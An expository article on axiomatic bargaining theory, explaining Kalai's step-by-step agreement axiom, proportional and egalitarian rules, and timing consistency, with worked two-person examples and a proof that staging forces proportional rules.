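# Step-by-step agreement and timing consistency as arguments for egalitarian and utilitarian rules

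## Bargaining problems, the rules compared, and two kinds of timing

Step-by-step agreement and timing consistency are two conditions that economists place on rules for sharing the gains from cooperation. Both belong to axiomatic bargaining theory, a branch of game theory in which researchers specify properties a good rule should have and then work out which rules have them. Step-by-step agreement requires that a group reach the same outcome whether it settles everything at once or settles part first and the rest later. Timing consistency requires that the outcome not depend on whether the group agrees before or after it learns how an uncertain event turned out.

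Very few rules meet these demands. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), the game theorist Ehud Kalai used step-by-step agreement to single out a family of rules whose symmetric member gives everyone an equal gain. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), the economist Roger Myerson showed that a strict form of timing consistency, combined with efficiency, leaves only utilitarian rules, which maximise a sum of utilities. A weaker form, with one further condition, leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The old dispute between equal shares and the greatest total therefore depends partly on questions about when people agree.

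### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) introduced the model. Two people can gain by working together in more than one way, and they have to settle on one. Nash reduced this situation to two objects. The feasible set $F$ contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreement. The disagreement point $d$, also called the baseline, lists the utilities they get if they fail to agree. Any point of $F$ other than $d$ needs everyone's consent, but each party can bring about $d$ alone by refusing.

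A bargaining rule, often called a "solution" in the literature, is a function that assigns to each bargaining problem one point of its feasible set. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two readings. Nash meant the rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do. It can also be read as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make, in which case an axiom is a standard that society wants arbitration to meet. On either reading, two negotiations with the same feasible set and baseline count as the same problem and get the same answer, however much they differ physically. This restriction, known as welfarism, applies to all the rules below, and critics have objected to it.

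The utilities are of a particular kind. Nash assumed that each person can rank uncertain prospects as well as certain ones, and does so consistently. It follows that a utility function $u$ exists under which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B).$$

A person's expected utility function is not unique. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. Preferences alone therefore do not determine the zero or the unit of a person's utility scale.

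Lotteries also make the feasible set convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose one agreement gives two people utilities of (8, 0) and another gives them (0, 2). If they toss a fair coin to choose between the two, their expected utilities are (4, 1), the midpoint. With other probabilities, they can reach every other point on the segment. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies and let a coin, or Sunday's weather, decide.

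Theorists usually add three more assumptions. The set is closed and bounded, so that a best point exists. At least one agreement makes everyone better off than disagreement. The set is also comprehensive, meaning that if the parties can reach some point, they can also reach any point between it and the baseline, because people can always throw utility away. Convexity is the most doubtful of these assumptions, and some results don't require it. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, drops it because the parties may have no randomising device or may think a matter too important to gamble on.

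### Four example sets

Take two people, Xenia and Yuri, whose utilities are $x$ and $y$. Both get 0 if they fail to agree, so the baseline is (0, 0), and no feasible agreement leaves either of them below it. Four feasible sets, all with $x, y \ge 0$, are enough to separate most of the rules:

- $S$: $x + 4y \le 8$
- $A$: $2x + y \le 18$
- $B$: $x + 2y \le 18$
- $R$: $x \le 4$ and $y \le 4$

The first three are triangles with a corner at the baseline, and $R$ is a square. In $S$, Xenia could get at most 8 and Yuri at most 2. In $A$, Xenia could get at most 9 and Yuri at most 18, and $B$ is the mirror image of $A$. $S$ and $R$ each fit entirely inside both $A$ and $B$.

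### The rules

The egalitarian rule picks the highest feasible point at which everyone's gain over the baseline is equal. As a formula, it picks

$$d + t\,(1, \dots, 1),$$

where $t$ is the largest number that keeps the point feasible. On $S$ this means setting $x = y = t$, so that $5t = 8$ and each person gets 1.6. On $A$ the equation is $3t = 18$, and each gets 6.

A proportional rule works the same way, except that gains are in a fixed ratio instead of equal. It picks $d + t\,(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ for some list of positive numbers $p$, again with the largest feasible $t$. If Xenia is to gain four units for every one Yuri gains, the rule picks (4, 1) on $S$ and (8, 2) on $A$. The ratio is part of the rule, so it does not change when the feasible set does.

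The utilitarian rule picks a point with the largest weighted sum of utilities,

$$w_1u_1 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

with weights that do not depend on the feasible set. With equal weights it goes to a corner in both triangles. In $S$ each unit that Yuri gives up is worth four to Xenia, so she gets everything and the outcome is (8, 0). In $A$ each unit she gives up is worth two to him, and the outcome is (0, 18). Ties can occur. With weights of 1 for Xenia and 4 for Yuri, every point on the sloping edge of $S$ scores 8, and the rule needs some way of choosing among them. (The relative utilitarian rule, which first rescales each person's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at their best feasible outcome, is a different thing, because its implicit weights move with the feasible set.)

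Nash's own rule maximises the product of the gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1) \times \dots \times (u_n - d_n),$$

over the feasible points that leave no one below the baseline. On the edge of $S$, where $y = (8 - x)/4$, the product $xy$ peaks at $x = 4$, which gives (4, 1). On $A$ the same calculation gives (4.5, 9).

The last rule, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. Let $a_i$ be the most that person $i$ can get at any feasible point where no one falls below the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks $d + t\,(a - d)$ with the largest feasible $t$. In $S$ these maximums are 8 and 2, and the largest feasible $t$ is 1/2, so the outcome is (4, 1).

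| Rule | Choice from $S$ | Choice from $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (1.6, 1.6) | (6, 6) |
| Nash | (4, 1) | (4.5, 9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4, 1) | (4.5, 9) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (8, 0) | (0, 18) |

On $B$ each rule picks the same point as on $A$ with the two numbers swapped. On the square $R$ all four rules pick (4, 4), since that point is best for both people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree on every triangle of this kind, giving each person half of their best hope. They differ if we cut off the top of $A$ by adding the limit $y \le 9$. Yuri's best hope then falls from 18 to 9, the same as Xenia's, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves to (6, 6), while the Nash choice stays at (4.5, 9).

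### The standard axioms

Pareto optimality, the efficiency condition, has a strong and a weak form. A point is strongly Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative gives someone more without giving anyone less. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative gives *everyone* more. In the square $R$, the point (4, 1) is weakly Pareto optimal because Xenia cannot get more than 4, but not strongly, because Yuri could have 4 without Xenia getting less. The four-to-one proportional rule picks that point. The egalitarian rule can also pick a point that is only weakly Pareto optimal. If $R$ is stretched upwards so that $y$ can reach 8, the rule still gives (4, 4), although (4, 8) would give Yuri more and Xenia no less. As Kıbrıs explains, the egalitarian rule is sure to be strongly Pareto optimal only where the outer edge of the feasible set has no flat or vertical stretches. The three triangles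 have none, so the two forms coincide there.

Individual rationality means that no one ends up below the disagreement point (the baseline). The egalitarian, proportional, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all satisfy it by construction, but the utilitarian formula does not include the baseline. If Yuri could secure 1 without an agreement, the baseline for $S$ would be (0, 1), but the utilitarian choice would still be (8, 0), and Yuri would lose by taking part. Some economists therefore restrict the maximisation to points at or above the baseline. With the baseline at (0, 0), this restriction makes no difference in the four example sets, but it will matter whenever an earlier agreement has raised the baseline.

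Symmetry requires equal outcomes in problems, such as $R$, that look the same from every party's position. Proportional rules with unequal ratios and utilitarian rules with unequal weights violate it.

Scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. Multiplying Yuri's utility by 4 doesn't change his preferences, but it turns $S$ into the symmetric triangle $x + y' \le 8$. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules now pick (4, 4), which is their old choice of (4, 1) in the new units. The egalitarian rule also picks (4, 4), but its old choice was (1.6, 1.6), so the change of units lowers Yuri's utility by 0.6 in his original units and raises Xenia's from 1.6 to 4. The utilitarian rule is even more sensitive to units. At a factor of 4, all points on the edge $x + y' = 8$ tie, and at a factor of 5 the rule gives everything to Yuri.

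Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the parties would choose some point from a large set, and that point is still available in a smaller set inside it, they choose it from the smaller set too. Nash argued that people who think a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to look outside a smaller set that contains it. The egalitarian, proportional and Nash rules satisfy the axiom, as does the utilitarian rule with consistent tie-breaking, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. In $A$ it gives (4.5, 9), and when the limit $y \le 9$ removes only points above that choice, Yuri drops from 9 to 6. Whether this is a fault is open to argument. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name "contraction independence" because calling the removed options "irrelevant" assumes the answer. He also recalls an early criticism by the game theorists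 Luce and Raiffa that a contraction can remove options that favoured one party in particular, and that some adjustment then seems to be called for.

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that individual rationality can replace Pareto optimality in that list without changing the result. Anyone who wants another rule therefore has to give up one of Nash's axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up independence. Egalitarians and utilitarians give up scale invariance, and they must explain what makes one person's units of utility comparable with another's.

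### Which rules compare people's utilities

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sorts the rules by what each requires utility numbers to mean. If the numbers only represent each person's preferences over lotteries, it makes no sense to say that Xenia gains more than Yuri, and only scale-invariant rules such as Nash's and Kalai–Smorodinsky are usable. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need numbers on a common scale. When people divide a resource and can all value their shares in money, willingness to pay provides that scale, and equal gains and total gains both have a plain meaning, though whether a dollar matters equally to a rich and a poor person is a further question. In other cases, somebody has to supply the scale from outside the model.

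Using the numbers $p$ and $w$ does not avoid this. The four-to-one proportional rule is the egalitarian rule applied after multiplying Yuri's utility by 4, since $x = 4y$ is the same line as $x = y'$. The weights in a utilitarian sum likewise act as exchange rates between people's units. So a theorem that singles out "the proportional rules" or "the utilitarian rules" identifies a family of rules, and choosing one of them requires a comparison between people that the theorem does not provide.

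Scale-invariant rules still respond to the curvature of a utility function, which reflects attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country joining the European Union bargains over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that it may charge on EU goods. If both sides' utilities are linear in the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 1/2. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, with utility $\sqrt{t}$ in place of $t$, it gets a worse deal under both rules, with the Nash tariff falling to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff to about 0.38.

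### Agreeing in stages and agreeing under uncertainty

"Timing" covers two separate questions. One is whether the parties reach an agreement all at once or in stages. Suppose Xenia and Yuri know that everything in $A$ is feasible. They can bargain over all of $A$ at once, with (0, 0) as their fallback, or they can first agree on a point in the smaller set $S$ and then bargain over $A$ with that point as their fallback. They face no uncertainty either way. The step-by-step axiom requires both routes to end at the same point. If a rule fails this axiom, whoever controls the agenda can influence the outcome.

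The other question is whether the parties agree before or after uncertainty about the feasible set resolves. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether $A$ or $B$ is feasible. Xenia and Yuri can wait for the toss and then bargain over whichever set they have, or they can agree beforehand on a plan with one clause for each result. Here the baseline stays at (0, 0) and the feasible set changes. Before the toss, the parties are choosing between pairs of expected utilities, and they can reach every average of a point from $A$ and a point from $B$. They can therefore trade across the two results, with Xenia giving way if $A$ comes up, where Yuri has more to gain, and Yuri giving way if $B$ does. Once the coin has landed, the person who was due to give way has nothing left to gain from the trade.

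Welfare economists call the two standpoints ex ante and ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2018) define them as considering individual preferences before and after uncertainty is resolved, and note that the principle of respecting unanimous preferences therefore has two versions. Myerson's linearity condition removes the difference between the standpoints by requiring the choice from an average of two feasible sets to equal the average of the choices from each.

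The feasible set is convex because Xenia and Yuri can agree to lotteries, such as a coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 2), which is one of their possible agreements inside $S$. The coin that decides between $A$ and $B$ is different because nobody chooses it, and it determines which agreements they will be able to reach. Averaging the two sets also assumes that both people assign the same probability to each result, and bargaining in stages involves no corresponding assumption.

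Real negotiations can mix the two. In the work on gradual negotiations, Rachmilevitch considers parties who know that a small set of options is feasible and are waiting to hear whether a larger one is. They fear that talks may collapse in the meantime, so they sign an interim contract that raises everyone's fallback. His axiom, "interim improvement", requires that some such contract leave the final agreement unchanged whichever set turns out to be feasible. The parties update the baseline, as in bargaining by stages, while the feasible set is still uncertain, and they need not agree on the probabilities. Other work studies the reverse case, in which the parties know the feasible set but are unsure of the baseline. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, finds that conditions on that kind of uncertainty admit a family of rules that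 includes both the egalitarian and the Nash rules, so it matters which part of the problem is uncertain.

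## Kalai's theorem: why splitting a negotiation into stages favours proportional rules

People often negotiate in stages because one part of the problem is easier or more urgent than the rest. Kalai identified the rules under which this doesn't change the final outcome.

### The axiom

Take two feasible sets, $S$ inside $T$, with the same disagreement point $d$. A rule $f$ satisfies the step-by-step axiom if

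$$f(T, d) = f(T, f(S, d)).$$

The left side is the outcome when the parties settle all of $T$ at once. The right side is the outcome when they settle $S$ first and then bargain over $T$ with their agreement on $S$ as the new baseline. Rachmilevitch applies the equation only if $T$ still contains a point that is better for everyone than $f(S, d)$. Otherwise, the parties have no joint gain left to negotiate over, and the second stage is not a bargaining problem.

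The agreement on $S$ must be binding, since otherwise the old baseline would still be the fallback in the second stage. The axiom also assumes that the parties settle $S$ as if there were no second stage. This assumption fits an arbitrator who applies a rule mechanically better than it fits bargainers who foresee the second stage and may hold out in the first because of it.

### Two routes through the example

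Suppose again that Xenia and Yuri can bargain over $A$ ($2x + y \le 18$) directly or settle $S$ ($x + 4y \le 8$) first.

Under the egalitarian rule, the bargainers reach the same outcome whether they negotiate in stages or directly over $A$. In stages, they first agree on (1.6, 1.6) from $S$. Each can then gain another 4.4 before they reach the edge of $A$, so they finish at (6, 6).

The Nash rule picks (4.5, 9) if they bargain over $A$ directly. If they settle $S$ first, it picks (4, 1). That agreement uses up $2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$ of the 18 units in the constraint, so their further gains $g$ and $h$ must satisfy $2g + h \le 9$. The product $gh$ is largest at $g = 2.25$ and $h = 4.5$, so they finish at (6.25, 5.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same numbers, because on triangles it too gives each person half of the most they could still gain. Settling $S$ first leaves Xenia with 1.75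 more and Yuri with 3.5 less than bargaining over $A$ directly.

Yuri can propose a different first stage. Let $S'$ be the mirror image of $S$, with $4x + y \le 8$. It also fits inside $A$. Both rules pick (1, 4) from $S'$, which leaves $2g + h \le 12$ for the second stage, and the final outcome is (4, 10).

| Rule | $A$ directly | $S$, then $A$ | $S'$, then $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
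| Proportional, four to one | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |
| Nash | (4.5, 9) | (6.25, 5.5) | (4, 10) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.5, 9) | (6.25, 5.5) | (4, 10) |

Whoever picks the first stage therefore decides who does better under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. If the first agreement is $(a, b)$, Xenia finishes with $4.5 + (2a - b)/4$ and Yuri with $9 - (2a - b)/2$. Splitting the negotiation leaves the outcome unchanged only when $b = 2a$, that is, when the first agreement lies on the straight line from the baseline to (4.5, 9).

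This problem arises because the ratio of gains under these two rules depends on the set the parties are dividing. It is four to one in $S$ and one to two in $A$. Xenia gains at the ratio that favours her in the first stage, and she keeps all of those gains in the second. A rule avoids this problem if its ratio is the same in every set, and Kalai's theorem shows that, under some modest further conditions, only such rules avoid it.

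The effect also gives people a reason not to sign interim agreements. Under the Nash rule, Yuri would refuse to settle $S$ once he knew that $A$ was coming, because he can expect 9 by waiting and only 5.5 by signing. Rachmilevitch makes the general point that if interim contracts affect the final outcome, the parties may strategically avoid them, even though a contract would protect them all if the talks collapsed.

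### The theorem

Kalai set the disagreement point at zero, so his feasible sets list gains over disagreement. Rachmilevitch notes in *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) that this implicitly assumes another axiom, translation invariance. If we add a constant to someone's utility in every outcome, including disagreement, the rule must add the same constant to that person's result and change nothing else. In the proof below, only points at or above the disagreement point count, and the feasible sets are convex, closed, bounded and comprehensive.

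The theorem has four explicit axioms:

- Weak Pareto optimality: no feasible point is better for everyone than the outcome.
- Strong individual rationality: everyone ends strictly above the baseline.
- Homogeneity: if we multiply *everyone's* utilities by the same positive number, we multiply the outcome by that number.
- The step-by-step axiom.

A rule satisfies all four if and only if it is proportional, meaning that there is a fixed list of positive numbers $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ such that, for every problem, the rule picks $d + t\,p$ with the largest feasible $t$.

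Homogeneity requires only that a group reach the same agreement when it measures all its utilities in cents instead of dollars. This is much weaker than scale invariance, which allows a different multiplier for each person.

One half of the theorem is immediate. Under a proportional rule, the parties move from the baseline in direction $p$ until they reach the edge of the set. If they stop at the edge of a smaller set and then continue in the same direction, they reach the same point. The other half takes four steps to prove.

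### The proof

The first step is to show that a larger feasible set hurts no one. Suppose $S$ lies inside $T$. By the step-by-step axiom, $f(T, d)$ equals $f(T, f(S, d))$. In that second problem $f(S, d)$ is the baseline, and individual rationality keeps everyone at or above it. So

$$f(T, d) = f(T, f(S, d)) \ge f(S, d).$$

This property is called monotonicity. The argument does not cover the case where $f(S, d)$ lies on the outer edge of $T$, because the axiom does not apply there. If $S$ is shrunk to 99 per cent of its size, however, homogeneity implies that the outcome also shrinks to 99 per cent. Since everyone's gain in $S$ was positive, everyone now has room to improve within $T$. The axiom therefore applies, and $f(T, d)$ is at least 99 per cent of $f(S, d)$ for each person. The same holds for every other fraction below one, so $f(T, d) \ge f(S, d)$.

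Monotonicity is restrictive on its own, as three nested sets illustrate. The smallest is the overlap of $A$ and $B$, where $2x + y \le 18$ and $x + 2y \le 18$. The next is $A$ with the extra limit $y \le 9$, and the largest is $A$ itself.

| Rule | Overlap of $A$ and $B$ | $A$ with $y \le 9$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Nash | (6, 6) | (4.5, 9) | (4.5, 9) |
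| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (4.5, 9) |

Each enlargement only adds options, yet Xenia loses 1.5 from one enlargement under the Nash rule and 1.5 from the other under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If she discovered the new options herself, she would have a reason not to reveal them. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, describes monotonicity axioms both as notions of fairness and as incentives to cooperate, and this example illustrates both.

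The second step is to find the direction $p$. Let $\Delta_r$ be the set of all non-negative gains that add up to at most $r$. For two people it is a triangle with equal sides along the axes. Let $p$ be the rule's choice from $\Delta_1$. By weak Pareto optimality, the entries of $p$ add up to 1, and by strong individual rationality they are all positive.

Now let the parties bargain over $\Delta_2$ in two stages, with $\Delta_1$ first. They settle on $p$. The further gains still open to them are those that add up to at most 1, so they face $\Delta_1$ again, only with a new starting point. By translation invariance they gain another $p$, and the outcome is $2p$. With $k$ equal stages, the outcome from $\Delta_k$ is $kp$. The argument runs downwards too: two stages of $\Delta_{1/2}$ make up $\Delta_1$, so each must contribute $p/2$. This settles every triangle whose size is a fraction. Any other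 triangle lies between fractional ones that are as close to it as we like, and monotonicity squeezes its outcome between theirs. Therefore

$$f(\Delta_r, 0) = r\,p \quad \text{for every } r > 0.$$

This would follow from homogeneity in one line. The longer argument, which Rachmilevitch uses in his work on gradual negotiations, is more informative because it shows that splitting the negotiation into stages itself forces the gains onto a single ray.

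The third step shows that the rule picks the top corner, $rp$, from the box of all gains between zero and $rp$. The box fits inside $\Delta_r$, with its corner on the edge, so the parties could settle the box first and finish with $\Delta_r$. Let $c$ be the rule's choice from the box. After this first stage the remaining gains form a smaller triangle, so the second stage adds some multiple of $p$. The final outcome has to be $rp$, so $c$ must also be a multiple of $p$. Weak Pareto optimality requires $c$ to reach the box's limit for at least one person, and the corner is the only multiple of $p$ that does so.

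The last step extends the result to every feasible set. Let $tp$ be the furthest point of a set $F$ along the ray. For any $s$ slightly below $t$, the box under $sp$ lies inside $F$, because $F$ is comprehensive. The parties can settle this box first, which gives them $sp$, and no one falls below that in the second stage. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily close to $t$, everyone gets at least what $tp$ gives them. In $A$, with equal gains, the parties can first settle the box in which neither gets more than 5.9, so both end up with at least 5.9. The same argument works for 5.99 and any other number below 6, so the outcome must give both at least 6, and (6, 6) is the only point of $A$ that does.

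That completes the proof if the edge of $F$ slopes at $tp$, because no other feasible point gives everyone at least as much. If the edge is flat or vertical there, somebody might get more than $tp$ gives them. To rule this out, we use the convexity of $F$ to enclose it in a slightly larger triangle (or its counterpart in higher dimensions) with a sloping edge that crosses the ray just beyond $tp$. The rule selects the crossing point from the triangle, and by monotonicity nobody gets more than that from $F$. As we move the crossing point towards $tp$, any possible excess over $tp$ shrinks to zero, so $f(F, 0) = t\,p$.

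If we add symmetry, the rule must treat both people alike in $\Delta_1$, so the entries of $p$ are equal and the rule is egalitarian. Kıbrıs gives a shorter proof for two people that starts from monotonicity and uses a square instead of the triangles. The square's top corner is the highest equal-gains point of the feasible set. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the rule picks that corner from the square, and by monotonicity neither person gets less from the full set. This proof fails without symmetry, because nothing yet determines which point the rule picks from the square.

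Later work derives Kalai's proportional rules from other axioms. Rachmilevitch uses individual rationality, translation invariance, continuity and interim improvement, his axiom about contracts signed before the feasible set is known. The step-by-step axiom and strong individual rationality together imply interim improvement, because the parties can always settle some smaller set well inside $S$ first, and its outcome is a contract of the required kind. Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, use a weakened version of an axiom about averages of disagreement points.

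### What individual rationality contributes

The plain utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point, so it satisfies the step-by-step equation $f(T, f(S, d)) = f(T, d)$. With equal weights, Xenia and Yuri get (8, 0) from $S$ and then (0, 18) from $A$, which is also the outcome of negotiating over $A$ directly.

However, Xenia drops from 8 to 0 along the way. The first agreement was supposed to become her fallback, but under this rule it doesn't protect her. The equation holds only because the first stage has no effect. If the rule must also satisfy individual rationality, an interim agreement becomes a floor, and the axiom then requires that this floor never distort the final result.

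Suppose we hold the utilitarian rule to this requirement by maximising the sum only over points at or above the current baseline. From $S$ the parties still get (8, 0). In $A$, Xenia must now keep at least 8, which leaves Yuri at most 2, so they finish at (8, 2). They would have reached (0, 18) if they had negotiated over $A$ directly. Starting with $S$ therefore gives Xenia 8 more units and Yuri 16 fewer, and lowers the total from 18 to 10. If they start with $S'$ instead, they get (0, 8) and then (0, 18), the same as the direct result. A group that cares about the total would have to choose its agenda carefully, and Xenia would have a strong incentive to obstruct that choice.

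Ordinary individual rationality, which only forbids losses, is not quite enough for the theorem. Rachmilevitch points out that the rule "stay at the disagreement point" trivially satisfies the step-by-step axiom. That rule harms nobody, but weak Pareto optimality excludes it because it forgoes all possible gains. Weak Pareto optimality does not exclude a dictatorial rule that gives Xenia the most she can get while Yuri stays at the baseline. This rule picks (8, 0) on $S$ and (9, 0) on $A$ by either route. It is also homogeneous and unaffected by staging, and it leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. Strong individual rationality excludes it by requiring that Yuri gain something. The dictatorial rule has $p = (1, 0)$, and as Thomson notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Kalai's definition of a proportional rule allows only positive weights.

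If we drop individual rationality altogether, we also allow rules like one Rachmilevitch describes, which moves everyone *down* from the baseline by equal amounts, as far as the feasible set allows. Requiring consistency across stages does not rule this out, because two stages of equal losses end at the same point as one long stage.

### The ratio comes from outside

A proportional rule follows the same ray in every feasible set, which conflicts with scale invariance. If we multiply Yuri's utility numbers by four, scale invariance requires the direction $(p_1, p_2)$ to become $(p_1, 4p_2)$, while the theorem requires it to stay the same. Both can hold only if $p_1$ or $p_2$ is zero. Kıbrıs and Gürsel Tapkı (2010) describe strong monotonicity and scale invariance as incompatible in Nash's model in *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement*. Dictatorial rules are an exception, since they satisfy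 both properties according to the survey by Kıbrıs, so the conflict arises for rules that give everyone a share.

It also explains what goes wrong with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. That rule equalises gains after rescaling each person's utility so that their best hope equals 1. Yuri's best hope is 2 in $S$ and 18 in $A$, so the exchange rate between his units and Xenia's changes between the stages. Staging is harmless only if the parties fix one exchange rate at the start and keep to it.

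The theorem leaves open which rate Xenia and Yuri should fix. Any efficient point of $A$ that gives both people something is the choice of some proportional rule: (6, 6) for a ratio of one to one, (8, 2) for four to one, (4.5, 9) for one to two. But the theorem requires the rate they choose on $A$ to apply to every other problem. If they find (4.5, 9) fair on $A$, they must give Yuri two units for each of Xenia's everywhere. On $B$ they must then accept (3.6, 7.2), even though $B$ is the mirror image of $A$ and the Nash rule would swap the numbers. On $S$ they get about (0.89, 1.78).

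Symmetry settles the ratio only once we have fixed the units, because a change of units can make a symmetric triangle lopsided. Someone who applies symmetry has already decided that one unit of Xenia's utility matters as much as one of Yuri's. Kalai acknowledges this in his subtitle, "Interpersonal Utility Comparisons".

Some economists have looked for ways to derive the ratio from the problem itself. Saglam calls Kalai's rules "exogenously proportional" and proposes a class in which the proportions depend on how asymmetric the parties' payoffs are. If the ratio varies from one set to another and the rule keeps Kalai's other axioms, the theorem implies that some way of splitting a negotiation into stages will change the outcome.

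### Efficiency and the lexicographic repair

The other drawback is that proportional rules satisfy only weak Pareto optimality. Suppose Xenia can get up to 2 and Yuri up to 10, regardless of what the other gets. The egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), even though Yuri could get 8 more without Xenia getting less.

An obvious repair is to raise everyone equally as far as possible and then, if someone can still gain without loss to anyone else, to let them. This is the lexicographic extension of the egalitarian rule. It picks (2, 10) from the box and is strongly Pareto optimal. But Rachmilevitch observes that it fails the step-by-step axiom, and it is easy to see why from an example. Let the larger set be $x + y \le 14$, which contains the box:

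- Directly, the lexicographic rule gives (7, 7).
- By stages, it gives (2, 10) first. The parties can then add only 2 more units between them, 1 each, and they finish at (3, 11).

Giving Yuri the extra 8 units takes nothing from Xenia in the first stage, but it leaves her with 4 fewer in the second because they have become part of his baseline. The plain egalitarian rule withholds them and gives (2, 2), then adds 5 each to reach (7, 7). Withholding them seems wasteful in the first stage, but it keeps the second stage fair by the rule's own standard.

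No repair can make a rule strongly Pareto optimal while keeping Kalai's other axioms. A strongly Pareto optimal rule is also weakly Pareto optimal, so if it satisfied the other axioms, the theorem would make it proportional. But no proportional rule is strongly Pareto optimal, because in a box whose sides do not match its ratio, it gives some player less than they could get without anyone else losing.

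How much this matters depends on whether the parties know which stage is the last. If they do, they can use the plain egalitarian rule at every stage and wait until the end to hand out any gains that leave no one else worse off. Every sequence of stages that leads to the same final feasible set then gives the same result. If another stage may always follow, they must choose between leaving some utility unused for now and giving someone an advantage in later stages. The problem does not arise if the boundary of every feasible set slopes downward throughout, because no one can then gain without someone else losing.

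### Roth's variant and the role of continuity

Kalai's proportional rules also have a characterisation that does not involve stages. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, gives an improved version, which he credits to Roth. On convex, comprehensive sets, a rule is proportional if and only if it satisfies homogeneity, strong individual rationality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, individual monotonicity and continuity. His definition of a proportional rule is slightly looser than Kalai's, but strong individual rationality again makes all the proportions positive.

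For two people, individual monotonicity means that Xenia does not lose when the feasible set grows and the most Yuri could get stays the same, and likewise with the names reversed. Continuity means that a small change in the feasible set never makes the outcome jump. The list omits weak Pareto optimality because Roth showed that it follows from the other conditions.

In the proof above, when the overlap of $A$ and $B$ grows into $A$ with $y \le 9$, the most Yuri could get stays at 9, yet the Nash rule reduces Xenia's payoff from 6 to 4.5. This violates individual monotonicity. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies that axiom but violates independence. The proportional rules satisfy both axioms but give up scale invariance.

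Roth (1979), in *Proportional Solutions to the Bargaining Problem*, extended the result to convex sets that need not be comprehensive, where the parties may be unable to throw utility away. In Carvalho's statement of the theorem, a rule that satisfies the first four axioms on all convex sets, and continuity on the comprehensive ones, must still be proportional. The extension also exposes a problem for egalitarians. Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 6). At every point in it, Yuri gains at least twice as much as Xenia, so the only point with equal gains is the baseline. Unless Yuri can discard utility, the egalitarian rule leaves both of them with nothing, even though Xenia could have gained 3 and Yuri 6.

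Carvalho's own contribution is a proof that continuity follows from the other four axioms on strictly comprehensive sets, whose outer edges have no flat or vertical stretches. He supposes that the rule jumps, then constructs two nested sets that agree wherever any one person gets nothing, but from which the rule picks two different points on the same sloping edge. Individual monotonicity requires that nobody lose in the move from the smaller set to the larger. But any move between two points on a sloping edge makes somebody worse off, so the rule cannot jump. On the wider class of comprehensive sets, continuity therefore needs to be assumed only where a sequence of sets approaches one with a flat or vertical stretch.

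There it cannot be dropped, and Carvalho gives a counterexample. In one version, Xenia and Yuri normally share gains four to one, but if Xenia can have her maximum while Yuri gets half as much as she does, they take that point. From $S$ and $A$ this rule picks (4, 1) and (8, 2), like the ordinary four-to-one rule. From the square $R$, where $x$ and $y$ can each reach 4, it picks (4, 2) instead of (4, 1). If we tilt the right-hand side of the square slightly, so that it runs from (4.04, 0) to (4, 4), the exception no longer applies and the outcome jumps to about (4.03, 1.01). The rule satisfies the other four axioms but is not proportional.

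But this rule violates the step-by-step axiom. If Xenia and Yuri settle $R$ first, they start the second stage from (4, 2). Their further gains in $A$ are then about 3.56 and 0.89, so they finish near (7.56, 2.89) instead of (8, 2). The proof from staging excludes rules of this kind without assuming continuity. In this respect, the step-by-step axiom is stronger than the pair of axioms that replaces it in Roth's version.

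### How many splits the axiom covers

The axiom is this strong because it applies to every pair of nested sets. The proof uses triangles with equal sides, boxes whose corners lie on a particular ray, and a sequence of boxes approaching the edge. Real negotiators would rarely divide an agenda this way. They would settle wages before pensions, or this year's budget before next year's.

Rachmilevitch makes a related criticism of his own axiom, which he says applies equally to Kalai's. The axiom is motivated by a process in which parties settle part of a problem and then the rest, but the formal condition is defined only in terms of sets of utilities. It therefore links the outcomes of any two problems with the same baseline and nested feasible sets, even if one is about wages, the other is about fishing rights, and neither is a stage of the other.

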